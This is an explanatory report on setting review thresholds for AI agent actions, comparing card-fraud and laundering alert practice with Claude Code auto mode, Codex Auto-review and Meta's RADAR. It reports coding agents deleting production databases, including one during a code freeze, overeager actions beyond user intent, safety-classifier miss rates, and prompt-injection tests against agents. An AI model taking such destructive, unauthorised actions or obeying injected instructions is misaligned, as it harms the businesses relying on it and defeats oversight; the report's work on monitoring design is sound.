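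Suppose the server agent proposes to delete old order records, which would save the shop $500 in storage fees. There is a 2% chance that a product recall will require the records, and losing them would then cost $20,000. The shop will know in a month whether there is a recall, and keeping the records until then would cost $50.

| Choice | No recall (98%) | Recall (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
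| Delete now | +$500 | −$19,500 | +$100 |
| Delete in a month without checking for a recall | +$450 | −$19,550 | +$50 |
| Wait a month, then delete only if there is no recall | +$450 | $0 | +$441 |

Deleting the records immediately has a positive average result, so a rule based only on today's choice would allow it, but waiting is $341 better. The difference between the last two rows, $391, is the *quasi-option value*, which OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this from the option value used in finance, which is the net gain from waiting ($341 here).

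This value depends on the shop learning something while it waits. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the example uses only averages. If the shop would know no more in a month than it does today, waiting would waste $50. If it would learn by then of only some of the recalls that would need the records, waiting would still be better as long as that share was more than about 13%.

A three-minute review wouldn't help, because the clerk can't know about next month's recall either. The shop needs a delay, which it could get without a clerk by moving the records to a folder that the system empties after 30 days. So for irreversible actions, the delay that the shop counted as a loss in c may be a benefit.

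Companies can't always tell in advance which actions are irreversible. The PocketOS deletion, described earlier as irreversible, wiped out months of customer data, according to Tom's Hardware. But ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the head of the company's cloud provider helped restore data. A company shouldn't plan on such help.

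### Three alternatives to a plain average

*Conditional value at risk* is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. A *chance constraint* instead limits the probability of a loss above some level. The table applies both to the server agent, assuming that it makes 50 mistakes a year:

| Tail index | Average loss | Average of the worst 1% of mistakes | Chance of a loss over $100,000 in a year |
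|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $300 | $6,460 | 0.2% |
| 1.1 | $1,100 | $72,400 | 2.5% |
| 0.7 | Infinite | Infinite | 33% |

Conditional value at risk measures the tail losses that a plain average can obscure. But the shop has to estimate it from the losses on which it has the least data, and it is infinite whenever the average is, so a manager who distrusts the average usually has even less reason to trust this measure.

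A chance constraint gives a usable number even when the average is infinite. Europe's Solvency II insurance rules work similarly. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) notes that they use a 99.5% *value at risk*, the loss that an insurer should exceed with a probability of 0.5%. If the shop limited the probability of yearly losses over $100,000 to the same 0.5%, it could allow 10 unstopped mistakes a year at an index of 1.1, so a reviewer would have to catch 80% of the 50 mistakes. At an index of 0.7, she would have to catch almost 99%.

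However, the constraint does not account for how far a loss exceeds the limit. It treats a 0.4% chance of losing $110,000 and a 0.4% chance of losing $50 million as equally acceptable. The rule described earlier for agents that act on stored memories partly avoids this by limiting both the expected loss and the probability of a very large loss, but the limit on expected loss fails if the expected loss is infinite.

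The third alternative is a rule that certain actions, such as deleting a database, always need a person's approval. This requires no probabilities, which helps when nobody has any, but it requires a complete list of dangerous actions and an approval step that the agent can't bypass. A list of approved tools might not have covered the stray access token that the PocketOS agent used. The rule also depends on the software that enforces it. In July 2025, according to Fortune (2025), a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze" that was meant to prevent any changes.

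### Does a huge loss mean that a person should always decide?

Even a perfect gate leaves the decision to a reviewer who may miss the error. For example, an action might have a 0.1% chance of being wrong, be worth $20 if correct and cost $2 to review. With a perfect reviewer, the shop should ask whenever a mistake would lose more than $2,000, however large the loss. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, asking is best only for losses between $2,500 and about $90,000. Above that, the expected loss from errors she misses exceeds the action's expected value after the review cost, so the shop should refuse the action. If she catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, asking is best only for losses between about $14,700 and $20,800.

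A huge loss is therefore a reason to forbid or restrict an action more often than a reason to ask about it. Compare the effect of reviewers on the server agent's losses with that of a $10,000 cap on the damage from any one mistake:

| Protection | Average loss per mistake, index 1.1 | Average loss per mistake, index 0.7 | Chance of a loss over $100,000 in a year, index 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,100 | Infinite | 2.5% |
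| Reviewer who catches 13.6% | $950 | Infinite | 2.1% |
| Reviewer who catches 80% | $220 | Infinite | 0.5% |
| $10,000 cap | $469 | $1,094 | 0% |
| Cap and reviewer who catches 80% | $94 | $219 | 0% |

At an index of 1.1, a good reviewer reduces the average more than the cap does. But if the average is infinite, stopping a fixed share of the mistakes leaves it infinite, while the cap makes it finite. The table assumes that reviewers catch large and small mistakes equally often. They may catch large ones more often, although most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that were clearly dangerous.

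*How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012) gives the same advice for any heavy-tailed loss, which is to limit the exposure instead of trying to calculate it. The limit has to be in the payment system or the server, where the agent can't exceed it, and not just a ceiling assumed in a spreadsheet.

The PocketOS incident shows what such limits might look like. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records how little time there was to intervene. As TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports, the company's founder put more of the blame on the surrounding systems than on the agent. He had an obvious reason to blame his suppliers, but the faults he described are specific:

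- **Backups.** They were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command deleted both. A copy that the agent had no power to delete would have reduced the loss to the time needed to restore it.
- **Permissions.** The access token worked across environments, so a mistake during routine work in a test environment reached the live database. A token that worked only in the test environment would have confined the damage there.
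- **Staged execution.** One call erased everything without any confirmation. If the provider had held deleted volumes for a few days before erasing them, the company could have recovered its data. A confirmation prompt would have been weaker protection, because someone might have approved it, or the agent might have answered it.

A spending cap does the same for payments. If the refund agent can't pay more than $500 at a time, the shop can't lose more than that on a single mistake. The agent could still make the same mistake a thousand times, so the shop also needs a daily limit on the total. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* similarly assumes that an insurer's solvency depends more on the number of victims than on the size of any one claim. For the kettle recall, the agent could pay ten customers first and the rest only after someone has checked those ten. For customer records, the shop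 could let the agent open only one customer's file at a time, which limits the size of a leak even though nobody can estimate the leak's cost well.

With these limits, the shop has to handle legitimate payments above the cap in some other way and pay to store and test separate backups. But the limits make the review threshold usable again. With a $10,000 cap, a perfect reviewer and a $2 review, the threshold is 0.71% at an index of 1.5, 0.43% at 1.1 and 0.18% at 0.7. The shop can pick a figure in that range without knowing which index is right.

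## What do fraud and money-laundering alerts show about review thresholds?

A bank that wrongly approves a card payment can lose little more than the amount of that payment. This limit has let card companies use expected-loss rules on ordinary data for years. Their experience is the closest precedent for the refund shop, where a cap on each payment similarly limits what the refund agent can lose.

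A fraud model gives each payment a score. The system approves payments with low scores, declines those with high scores and sends the rest to an analyst, the same three options as in the refund shop. Fraud in an approved payment usually comes to light weeks later, when the cardholder disputes the charge. If a payment is declined, it may never be clear whether it was fraudulent, because there is no charge to dispute.

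### Thresholds that fall as the amount rises

In *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015), by Bahnsen and colleagues, a missed card fraud costs the amount of the payment (L), and every alert costs a fixed fee to investigate (c), whether or not the payment was fraudulent. The alert threshold is therefore a fraud probability of c/L. If an investigation costs $5, the threshold is 25% for a $20 payment and 0.1% for a $5,000 payment.

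Bahnsen and colleagues introduced this approach to card fraud detection in 2013 under the name *Bayes minimum risk*, which means choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. On data from one European card processor, they reported costs up to 23% lower than with standard methods. Their cost model leaves out the annoyance to honest cardholders whose payments fail, so it gives a threshold for investigating a payment but not for declining it outright.

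Later work extended the idea to bank transfers, as in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020). But thieves often test a stolen card on one or two small purchases before making a large one, and *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) warns that a system that counts only the amount may miss these tests. With a $5 investigation fee, such a system would never flag a $2 payment. If an undetected test leads to another $300 of fraud on average, however, L is $302 and the threshold is 1.7%. The refund shop has the same problem when a fraudster tries a $5 claim to see what the agent will accept.

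### When European payment providers may skip authentication

European law ties a check to both the amount and a measured error rate. *Strong customer authentication* requires a customer to prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. Under an EU regulation from 2018, a payment provider may skip this step for an online card payment that looks low-risk, as long as the provider's overall fraud rate is low enough for the amount:

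| Largest payment | Highest fraud rate allowed | Fraud rate × largest payment |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 |

The European Commission proposed replacing the underlying payments law in 2023, so providers should check which figures are in force.

If authentication cost the same for every payment and stopped all fraud, an expected-loss rule would keep the last column constant. The values in the first two rows are nearly equal, but at €500 a constant limit of 13 cents would allow a fraud rate of 0.026%, and the regulation allows less than half of that. The last column only roughly estimates the expected loss, because the fraud rate covers all of the provider's online card payments, and a particular €500 payment may be much riskier or safer than average.

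The regulation also withdraws the exemption from a provider whose fraud rate stays above the limit for two quarters in a row. A shop could similarly let its agent pay refunds in a given size band without review while random audits show an error rate below that band's limit, and withdraw the permission when they don't. If a review costs $2 and catches every mistake, and each mistaken refund costs the shop $60 in staff time on top of the refund itself, the limits are 1.25% for refunds up to $100, 0.5% up to $340 and 0.2% up to $940.

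### Assigning alerts to analysts with different weaknesses

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method for dividing alerts among fraud analysts who have different blind spots and limited time. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent. A second estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that case correctly, using past cases that were each reviewed by only one analyst. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, keeping each analyst within their workload limit.

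Assigning a batch of alerts together can greatly reduce the expected cost of mistakes compared with assigning them one at a time. Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one more alert. The expected cost of mistakes on the first alert is $4 if Ana reviews it and $6 if Ben does. On the second, it is $5 for Ana and $20 for Ben. A system that handles the alerts in order gives the first to Ana and the second to Ben, for a total of $24. A system that considers both alerts together gives the first to Ben and the second to Ana, for a total of $11.

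Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic applications for bank accounts, with nine simulated analysts and a classifier. In the main setting, missing a fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest applicant. With the cost of a missed fraud set at 1, the average costs per 100 alerts were:

| Method | Fewer alerts | More alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every alert | 4.79 | 5.27 |
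| Let the classifier decide | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Assign alerts at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Earlier method that learns each analyst's errors separately | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

The paper reports an average cost reduction of 8.4% across six settings, which is close to DeCCaF's advantage over the earlier learning method. The average reduction is about 25% compared with letting the classifier decide everything. In one of the six settings, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

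The experiment is better evidence about who should review an alert than about whether a person needs to review it at all, because the classifier and the nine simulated analysts each had to take about a tenth of the alerts, and the costs leave out the analysts' time. The researchers also designed the simulated analysts to do better, on average, than a policy of rejecting every alert. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

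This kind of modelling did less well on a related dataset, *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), which simulated 50 analysts with varied habits, such as following the model's score too closely or rejecting older applicants too often. The simplest method declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, gave the next highest to analysts at random until their time ran out, and accepted the rest. With mixed teams, its total loss was between 746 and 768, again counting a missed fraud as 1. Two methods that tried to predict each analyst's mistakes had losses between 765 and 790, and the fraud model alone had a loss of 918. The researchers suggest that there were too few examples of fraud to learn each analyst's errors well. One of the predictive methods did best when all the analysts shared a simple, predictable habit.

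FiFAR also gives some evidence about how much to review. With the simple method and mixed teams, raising the analysts' review limit from 20% to 50% of applications lowered the average cost from 757 to 754. That saving is equivalent to about three missed frauds, before counting the analysts' wages.

The average cost also doesn't show who bears it. The fraud model alone wrongly declined older applicants about three times as often as younger ones, and randomly assigning cases to analysts made this disparity slightly worse. A shop that uses one value of V for every customer wouldn't notice a similar pattern in its refusals.

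DeCCaF could also be unfair to the analysts. If it sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, her measured accuracy will fall. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly assigned cases, which would also show whether an analyst's accuracy had changed. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to teams whose members come and go and whose reliability changes over time.

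### Instant payments that nobody can reverse

Banks can recover some card payments through disputes and chargebacks, but many instant transfers are final. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. In 2025, the central bank's recovery mechanism returned only 9% of the contested value it accepted, mainly because criminals move stolen money on within minutes. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If no analyst has decided by then, the payment goes through. By contrast, OpenAI advises that a cybersecurity agent's action should not run if its review times out.

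PixSim assumes that blocking an honest payment does 50 reais of harm plus 2% of the amount. Without any intervention, simulated victims lost 78.5% of the money and got the rest back. These two assumptions are enough to calculate when blocking a payment is better than letting it through, if no analyst is available:

| Payment | Block when the probability of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 reais | 39.8% |
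| 400 reais | 15.6% |
| 2,000 reais | 5.4% |
| 20,000 reais | 2.8% |

The threshold never falls below about 2.5%, because the harm from a wrongly blocked payment also grows with the amount. In the refund shop, V might similarly grow with the size of the refund.

Zeimarani and colleagues compared rules based on the fraud score. One rule used a fixed cutoff for review and a higher one for blocking. Another raised the review cutoff as the analysts' queue grew. They didn't test this kind of amount-dependent cutoff.

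| Rule | Value lost, six analysts | Value stopped at the victim's payment, six analysts | Value lost, three analysts | Value stopped at the victim's payment, three analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.5% | 0% | 78.5% | 0% |
| Fixed cutoffs | 12.1% | 56.5% | 32.0% | 24.4% |
| Cutoff that rises with the queue | 22.1% | 51.6% | 31.4% | 40.2% |

With six analysts, the fixed cutoffs lost less than the queue-aware rule. With three, the two lost about the same amount, and 77% of the alerts from the fixed cutoffs expired before anyone looked at them. But the simulation applies each rule at every bank, so some of the savings come from stopping the criminals' later transfers. For a bank acting alone, the relevant measure is how much each rule stops at the victim's payment, and with three analysts the queue-aware rule stopped far more there.

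When analysts worked mattered as much as how many there were. When six analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of alerts from the fixed cutoffs expired. Scheduling the same hours to match when payments arrived reduced this to 2%.

With a poor fraud model (an AUROC of 70%), the fixed cutoffs blocked about 423,000 honest payments in the 20-day test. The combined loss and harm came to 7.8 times the money at stake, which was much worse than doing nothing. Zeimarani and colleagues matched the simulator's recovery rates to central-bank data, but they had no public data on analysts' accuracy or speed. They assumed that reviews take about six minutes and catch 50% to 85% of fraud, depending on its type. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how queues can make a rule fail than of how much money a real bank would save.

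### Evidence that goes out of date

Before letting a system approve payments automatically, a bank needs recent evidence that few of them are fraudulent. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) tests a procedure that allows automatic approval only in score ranges where random audits put the fraud rate below a set limit, and sends all other payments to an analyst.

On one day of online shopping data, the limit on the fraud rate among approved payments was 2%. The system had true labels for 6,643 audited payments in the approved range, and 85 of them were fraudulent. This gave an upper bound of 1.91% on the fraud rate, which was below the limit, so the system could approve payments in that range. It approved 2,777 payments and left 490 for analysts, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. In all, people checked 24.4% of the day's payments. The actual fraud rate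 among the approved payments was 1.48%.

Audits support automation but also take up the time that automation is meant to save. When Deng varied the share of these payments selected for audit, the total share that people had to check was lowest at an audit rate of 10%:

| Audit rate | Total checked by people |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

With too few audits, the evidence supported less automation. With too many, the audits themselves became the main work.

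Deng also proves that old audits can't guarantee today's fraud rate unless the bank assumes some limit on how fast fraud changes. In the shopping data, the system could approve 84.4% of payments on average if the bank assumed no change. If the bank allowed for the fraud rate to rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, the average fell to 5.4%, because the evidence was about two weeks old.

The fraud rate can also depend on whether it is measured by count or by value. The rate by value was about three times the rate by count in a set of European card payments, but less than a twentieth of it in data on Bitcoin transactions. European authentication rules measure fraud by value, which is closer to what an expected-loss model needs.

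### Money-laundering alerts and the missing answer

The Bitcoin data concerned money laundering, and Deng had to leave out every transaction whose true status was unknown. A bank monitoring its own customers can't do that, because it seldom learns whether a suspicious payment was criminal. Victims of card fraud usually complain, but in money laundering the customer may be the criminal, and US law forbids the bank to tell customers that it has reported them.

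Banks look for money laundering with rules that flag activity such as large cash deposits or money that leaves an account soon after it arrives. An analyst closes each alert or escalates it, and the bank may then file a suspicious activity report with the government. Banks test a rule's threshold by examining cases on both sides of it. In *above-the-line testing*, they review alerts just over the threshold to see whether they could safely raise it. In below-the-line testing, mentioned earlier, they sample cases just under the threshold to see whether they should lower it.

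Suppose a rule flags anyone who deposits more than $9,000 in cash in a month, and each investigation costs $50. If 2 of 400 alerts between $9,000 and $10,000 led to a report, each report cost $10,000 to find. If 20 of 400 randomly sampled customers between $8,000 and $9,000 also warranted a report, each of those cost $1,000 to find. In this range, the amount deposited poorly predicts who warrants a report. Raising the threshold would save money but still miss the customers between $8,000 and $9,000, who warrant reports more often.

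The bank can use these tests to estimate its cost per report but not L, because nobody knows how much crime a report prevents. The tests also measure what an analyst found suspicious, which may differ from what was criminal. If the bank's analysts don't recognise a laundering method, both tests will make that method look safe.

A high share of false alerts doesn't show that a review threshold is wrong. In the DeCCaF experiments, about 89% to 94% of the alerts given to the simulated analysts concerned honest applicants, and reviewing the alerts still reduced costs. For laundering alerts, the often cited false share of 90% to 95% is of little use without knowing which banks it covers and what counted as false, because an alert that led to no report may still have concerned a criminal.

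The law limits how a bank can use expected loss. A US bank can consider cost when deciding what to monitor, but it generally has to report suspected laundering in a transaction of $5,000 or more, even if the report costs more than any harm it prevents. New York's Part 504, which took effect in 2017, requires banks under the state's supervision to base their monitoring on their own risk assessment, test it before and after launch, and document the reasons for their thresholds. The board or a senior officer has to certify compliance each year.

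In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to have models checked by people who didn't build them and to compare predictions with outcomes. That comparison is straightforward for card fraud, but for money laundering, banks usually have only another analyst's opinion to compare against.

### Which agent actions resemble which alerts

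Fraud alerts are a useful precedent for reviewing an agent action only if the company can bound the loss and eventually learn whether the action was wrong.

| Agent action | Closest precedent | When the company learns the truth | Sensible basis for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a refund or buying supplies | Card payment | Within weeks, from disputes and audits | Threshold that varies with the amount |
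| Sending a bank transfer | Instant payment | Often soon, but too late to recover the money | Decision before payment, with enough reviewers to meet the deadline |
| Giving someone access to customer records | Laundering alert | Sometimes never | Legal duties and fixed rules, with random investigations |
| Deleting a database | Neither | Usually at once | Limits on what the agent can delete |

A company can tune the review threshold for an agent's refunds as a card company tunes its fraud alerts, because it can estimate the error rate from thousands of similar cases and read the amount at stake from the order. For access to customer records, it can measure how often a second reviewer would have disagreed with the agent, but a low rate might mean only that both missed the same misuse. The company should therefore be much more reluctant to relax checks on record access than on refunds, even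 if the agent has a good track record.

One agent may face both kinds of problem. A thief might buy a coffee machine with a stolen card and ask for the refund on a different card. The return could be genuine and the price correct, so the shop would have no reason to complain and might never discover that it had helped launder the money. Lowering the $400 review threshold wouldn't help much if the clerk checks only the parcel and the price. Requiring refunds to go to the original card would stop this method without an estimate of p.

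## Do deployed agents follow an expected-loss rule?

Card companies can calculate an alert threshold from the size of a payment and the cost of an investigation. No company appears to have published a threshold calculated this way for AI agent actions. AI companies, cloud providers and regulators mostly sort actions into categories, such as actions that always run, actions that need a person's approval and actions that never run.

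### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives the order in which auto mode checks each action:

1. Rules written by the user or their company come first. Deny rules block an action, ask rules send it to a person, and narrow allow rules usually let it run.
2. Most actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the project folder, run without further checks.
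3. A classifier, which is a separate AI model, judges nearly everything else, including most commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand.

An expected-loss rule would also skip the checks in step 2. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) notes that people can review project edits afterwards through version control, which keeps earlier copies of each file. A mistake in these edits usually does little harm.

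According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier follows two kinds of prohibition. A soft denial doesn't apply if the user has asked for that exact action. For example, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, but a specific instruction to do so does. This works like a threshold, because an explicit request makes it less likely that the action is a mistake. A hard denial, such as the built-in one against leaking private data, applies whatever the user wants, so no estimate of p can change the result. The limits of three and 20 blocks are also fixed, whether the agent is working on scratch files or a live database.

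On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. By late November, its documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, for users with a recent version. Administrators can turn it off, and organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law start in manual mode. Unattended runs also start in manual mode, and in those runs Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it.

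### What the error rates imply

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier's first stage is fast and leans towards blocking, and its second stage reasons more carefully about whatever the first flags.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
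| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The sample had only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the possible loss but mistook something the user had said for approval.

The second stage is worthwhile only if a miss isn't too much worse than a false alarm. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 81 false alarms and adds about 0.1 misses per 1,000 calls, so it is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. If one call in 10,000 is dangerous, the limit is about 7,800 times. Anthropic tuned the stages without publishing a ratio like this. A false alarm usually leads to one retry. If a retry costs 10 cents, the second stage is worthwhile only if the average miss costs less than $78 in the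 first case and $780 in the second.

The same error rates help explain why auto mode checks so many actions. If the refund shop could buy a classifier that caught 83% of wrong refunds and blocked 0.4% of correct ones, at one cent a check, its review threshold would be 0.027%. The shop should check almost every refund because each check costs so little.

The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the kind of error. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a miss rate of 81.0% on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which it describes as a fundamentally different workload. A company therefore needs a separate catch rate for each kind of error it worries about. Anthropic warns that auto mode can't replace careful human review of high-stakes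 infrastructure.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

An approval rate alone can't show whether people review commands carefully. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic took this as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. That may well be true, but if 30 in 1,000 commands are bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Someone who rejects 3% of commands at random would have the same approval rate but stop only about one of the 30 bad ones.

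The 39% rejection rate for plans, mentioned earlier, isn't a fair comparison because the rejection option is labeled "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell Claude what to change.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are more informative. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. These users apparently thought that reviewing each command was not worth the time. They may have been wrong, and some were probably weighing their own time against a loss that their employer would bear.

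### Serious harm in flagged sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, described earlier, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, a level comparable to deleting rows from a live database. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

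People chose their own mode in this comparison rather than being randomly assigned, which is a likely source of bias. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes how Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that can cause serious harm, even if those people review carefully.

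The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it can show a difference between modes that are equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all 24 in each mode, but flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, the harm rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

The bias could also go the other way. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, so an auto mode session may contain more actions and more chances to do harm. A better test would randomly assign new users to a mode and count the harm in a random sample of all their sessions.

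### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and must ask the user before doing anything outside it. With Auto-review, a second agent answers these requests instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. At 30 seconds per prompt, a person would need six hours to approve all 720 actions manually, but only 90 seconds to answer the three prompts. In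 a separate test on synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, the reviewer stopped 90.3%.

The sandbox is a fixed limit, while the reviewer's judgement is closer to a threshold. The reviewer weighs the likely harm against what the user asked for, and may approve a risky action the user explicitly requested. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation from May 2026 describes another fixed limit, under which Codex stops its current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The second condition depends on the recent denial rate, whereas Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks applies to the whole session, so a very long session could reach it through false alarms alone. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, that would take about 5,000 harmless calls.

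In the May documentation, Auto-review was an option that users or administrators had to select. OpenAI released a new version around the beginning of August. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* page tells users to choose their sandbox and approval settings according to their "risk tolerance", but gives no formula for converting that tolerance into a threshold.

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested auto mode and Auto-review against hostile instructions hidden in content that the agents read. Anthropic, which paid for the test, reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against its three models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this gap seems to come from the underlying models. Without these safeguards, the success rates were 0.09% for Anthropic's models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks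 that would otherwise have succeeded, while auto mode had very few to stop.

### Meta's numerical threshold

The closest published example of a numerical review threshold is RADAR, a system Meta uses to approve some changes to its code without human review (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). One model scores how likely each change is to cause a production incident. Another reviews the code, and its confidence score that the change is safe must be at least 8 out of 10.

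The cutoffs on the first model's score are percentiles. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if it is among the safest 5% of all changes. In one part of the company, the cutoff is the safest 20% for most AI-written changes and the safest 50% for automated tasks with a good safety record. Each part of the company can adjust the cutoffs to suit its "risk appetite".

A percentile shows how risky an action is compared with others, not how likely it is to be wrong. If the refund shop paid the safest half of its refunds without review, it would still do so after an update that made every refund twice as likely to be wrong. A refund in the middle of the ranking might go from a 0.3% chance of error to 0.6%, which is above the 0.5% threshold, but the shop would still pay it without review.

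Meta also relaxed one cutoff from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. To judge the new cutoff by expected loss, Meta would need to know how often the newly approved changes caused incidents. If a review cost $20, an incident cost $50,000 and reviewers missed nothing, Meta should relax the cutoff until 1 in 2,500 changes at the cutoff caused an incident. The paper doesn't give the incident rate for the newly approved changes or the costs of reviews and incidents.

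Changes reviewed by RADAR reportedly caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them a third as often. This is encouraging, but RADAR selects changes that already look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents whether or not its review helps. According to a footnote, experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have detected any of them. If they were right, human review of those changes would have had a catch rate of zero.

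RADAR also applies its threshold within fixed categories. Code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts, always goes to a person for review, however low its risk score. An automated task can qualify for RADAR only if it has caused no incidents in the past 60 days, and Meta limits how many of its changes can go through each day.

### Tiers in official guidance

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends three tiers of human oversight in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions run while an operator is kept informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. AWS bases the tiers on impact and reversibility, which are parts of L, and not on how likely the action is to be wrong. It also recommends a time limit on each approval, after which the request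 goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default.

Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, asks banks to apply controls in proportion to their risk exposure and use of AI, according to a letter in The Business Times. A separate MAS framework covers how banks authorise, record and escalate agents' actions. The letter suggests considering customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. That list is closer to an expected-loss rule than MAS's proportionality standard because it includes uncertainty, but the letter argues that no single formula can show whether a checkpoint works.

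Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness, to make effective human oversight possible. People must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop the system. Oversight has to be proportionate to the risk, but the Act sets no error probability above which a person must review a decision. For remote biometric identification, however, it requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

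The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent or coding agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

### Why companies use categories

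Lack of data is probably the best reason to use categories. In the earlier example of deleting a database that has no backup, the threshold was about 0.005%. By the rule of three, a company would need about 57,000 deletions without a mistake to show that its agent's error rate was below that threshold. No company can wait for that evidence, so it makes sense to forbid such deletions or always require approval. Even Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions to test its classifier on.

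Categories are also easier to defend after something goes wrong. A company that requires approval for every deletion can check whether anyone broke the rule. A company that skipped a $2 review because the expected loss was $1.90 has to justify both numbers to people who already know that the data is gone. For this kind of accountability, AWS recommends recording who made each decision, when and why. Sometimes the law sets the rule, as when it requires US banks to report suspected money laundering whatever the report costs.

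Fixed rules are also simpler to operate. Anthropic warns that when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, it may lose a user's instruction not to publish anything, but a deny rule in the settings stays in force.

A category rule can do as well as a calculated threshold. In the earlier example with 500 refunds of $5 and 100 of $4,000, a rule to review everything over $1,000 would have made the same choices as the expected-loss rule. Categories do worse when the error probability varies a lot within them, as it does between a refund claim supported by a warehouse scan of the return and one supported by a photograph of a cracked machine.

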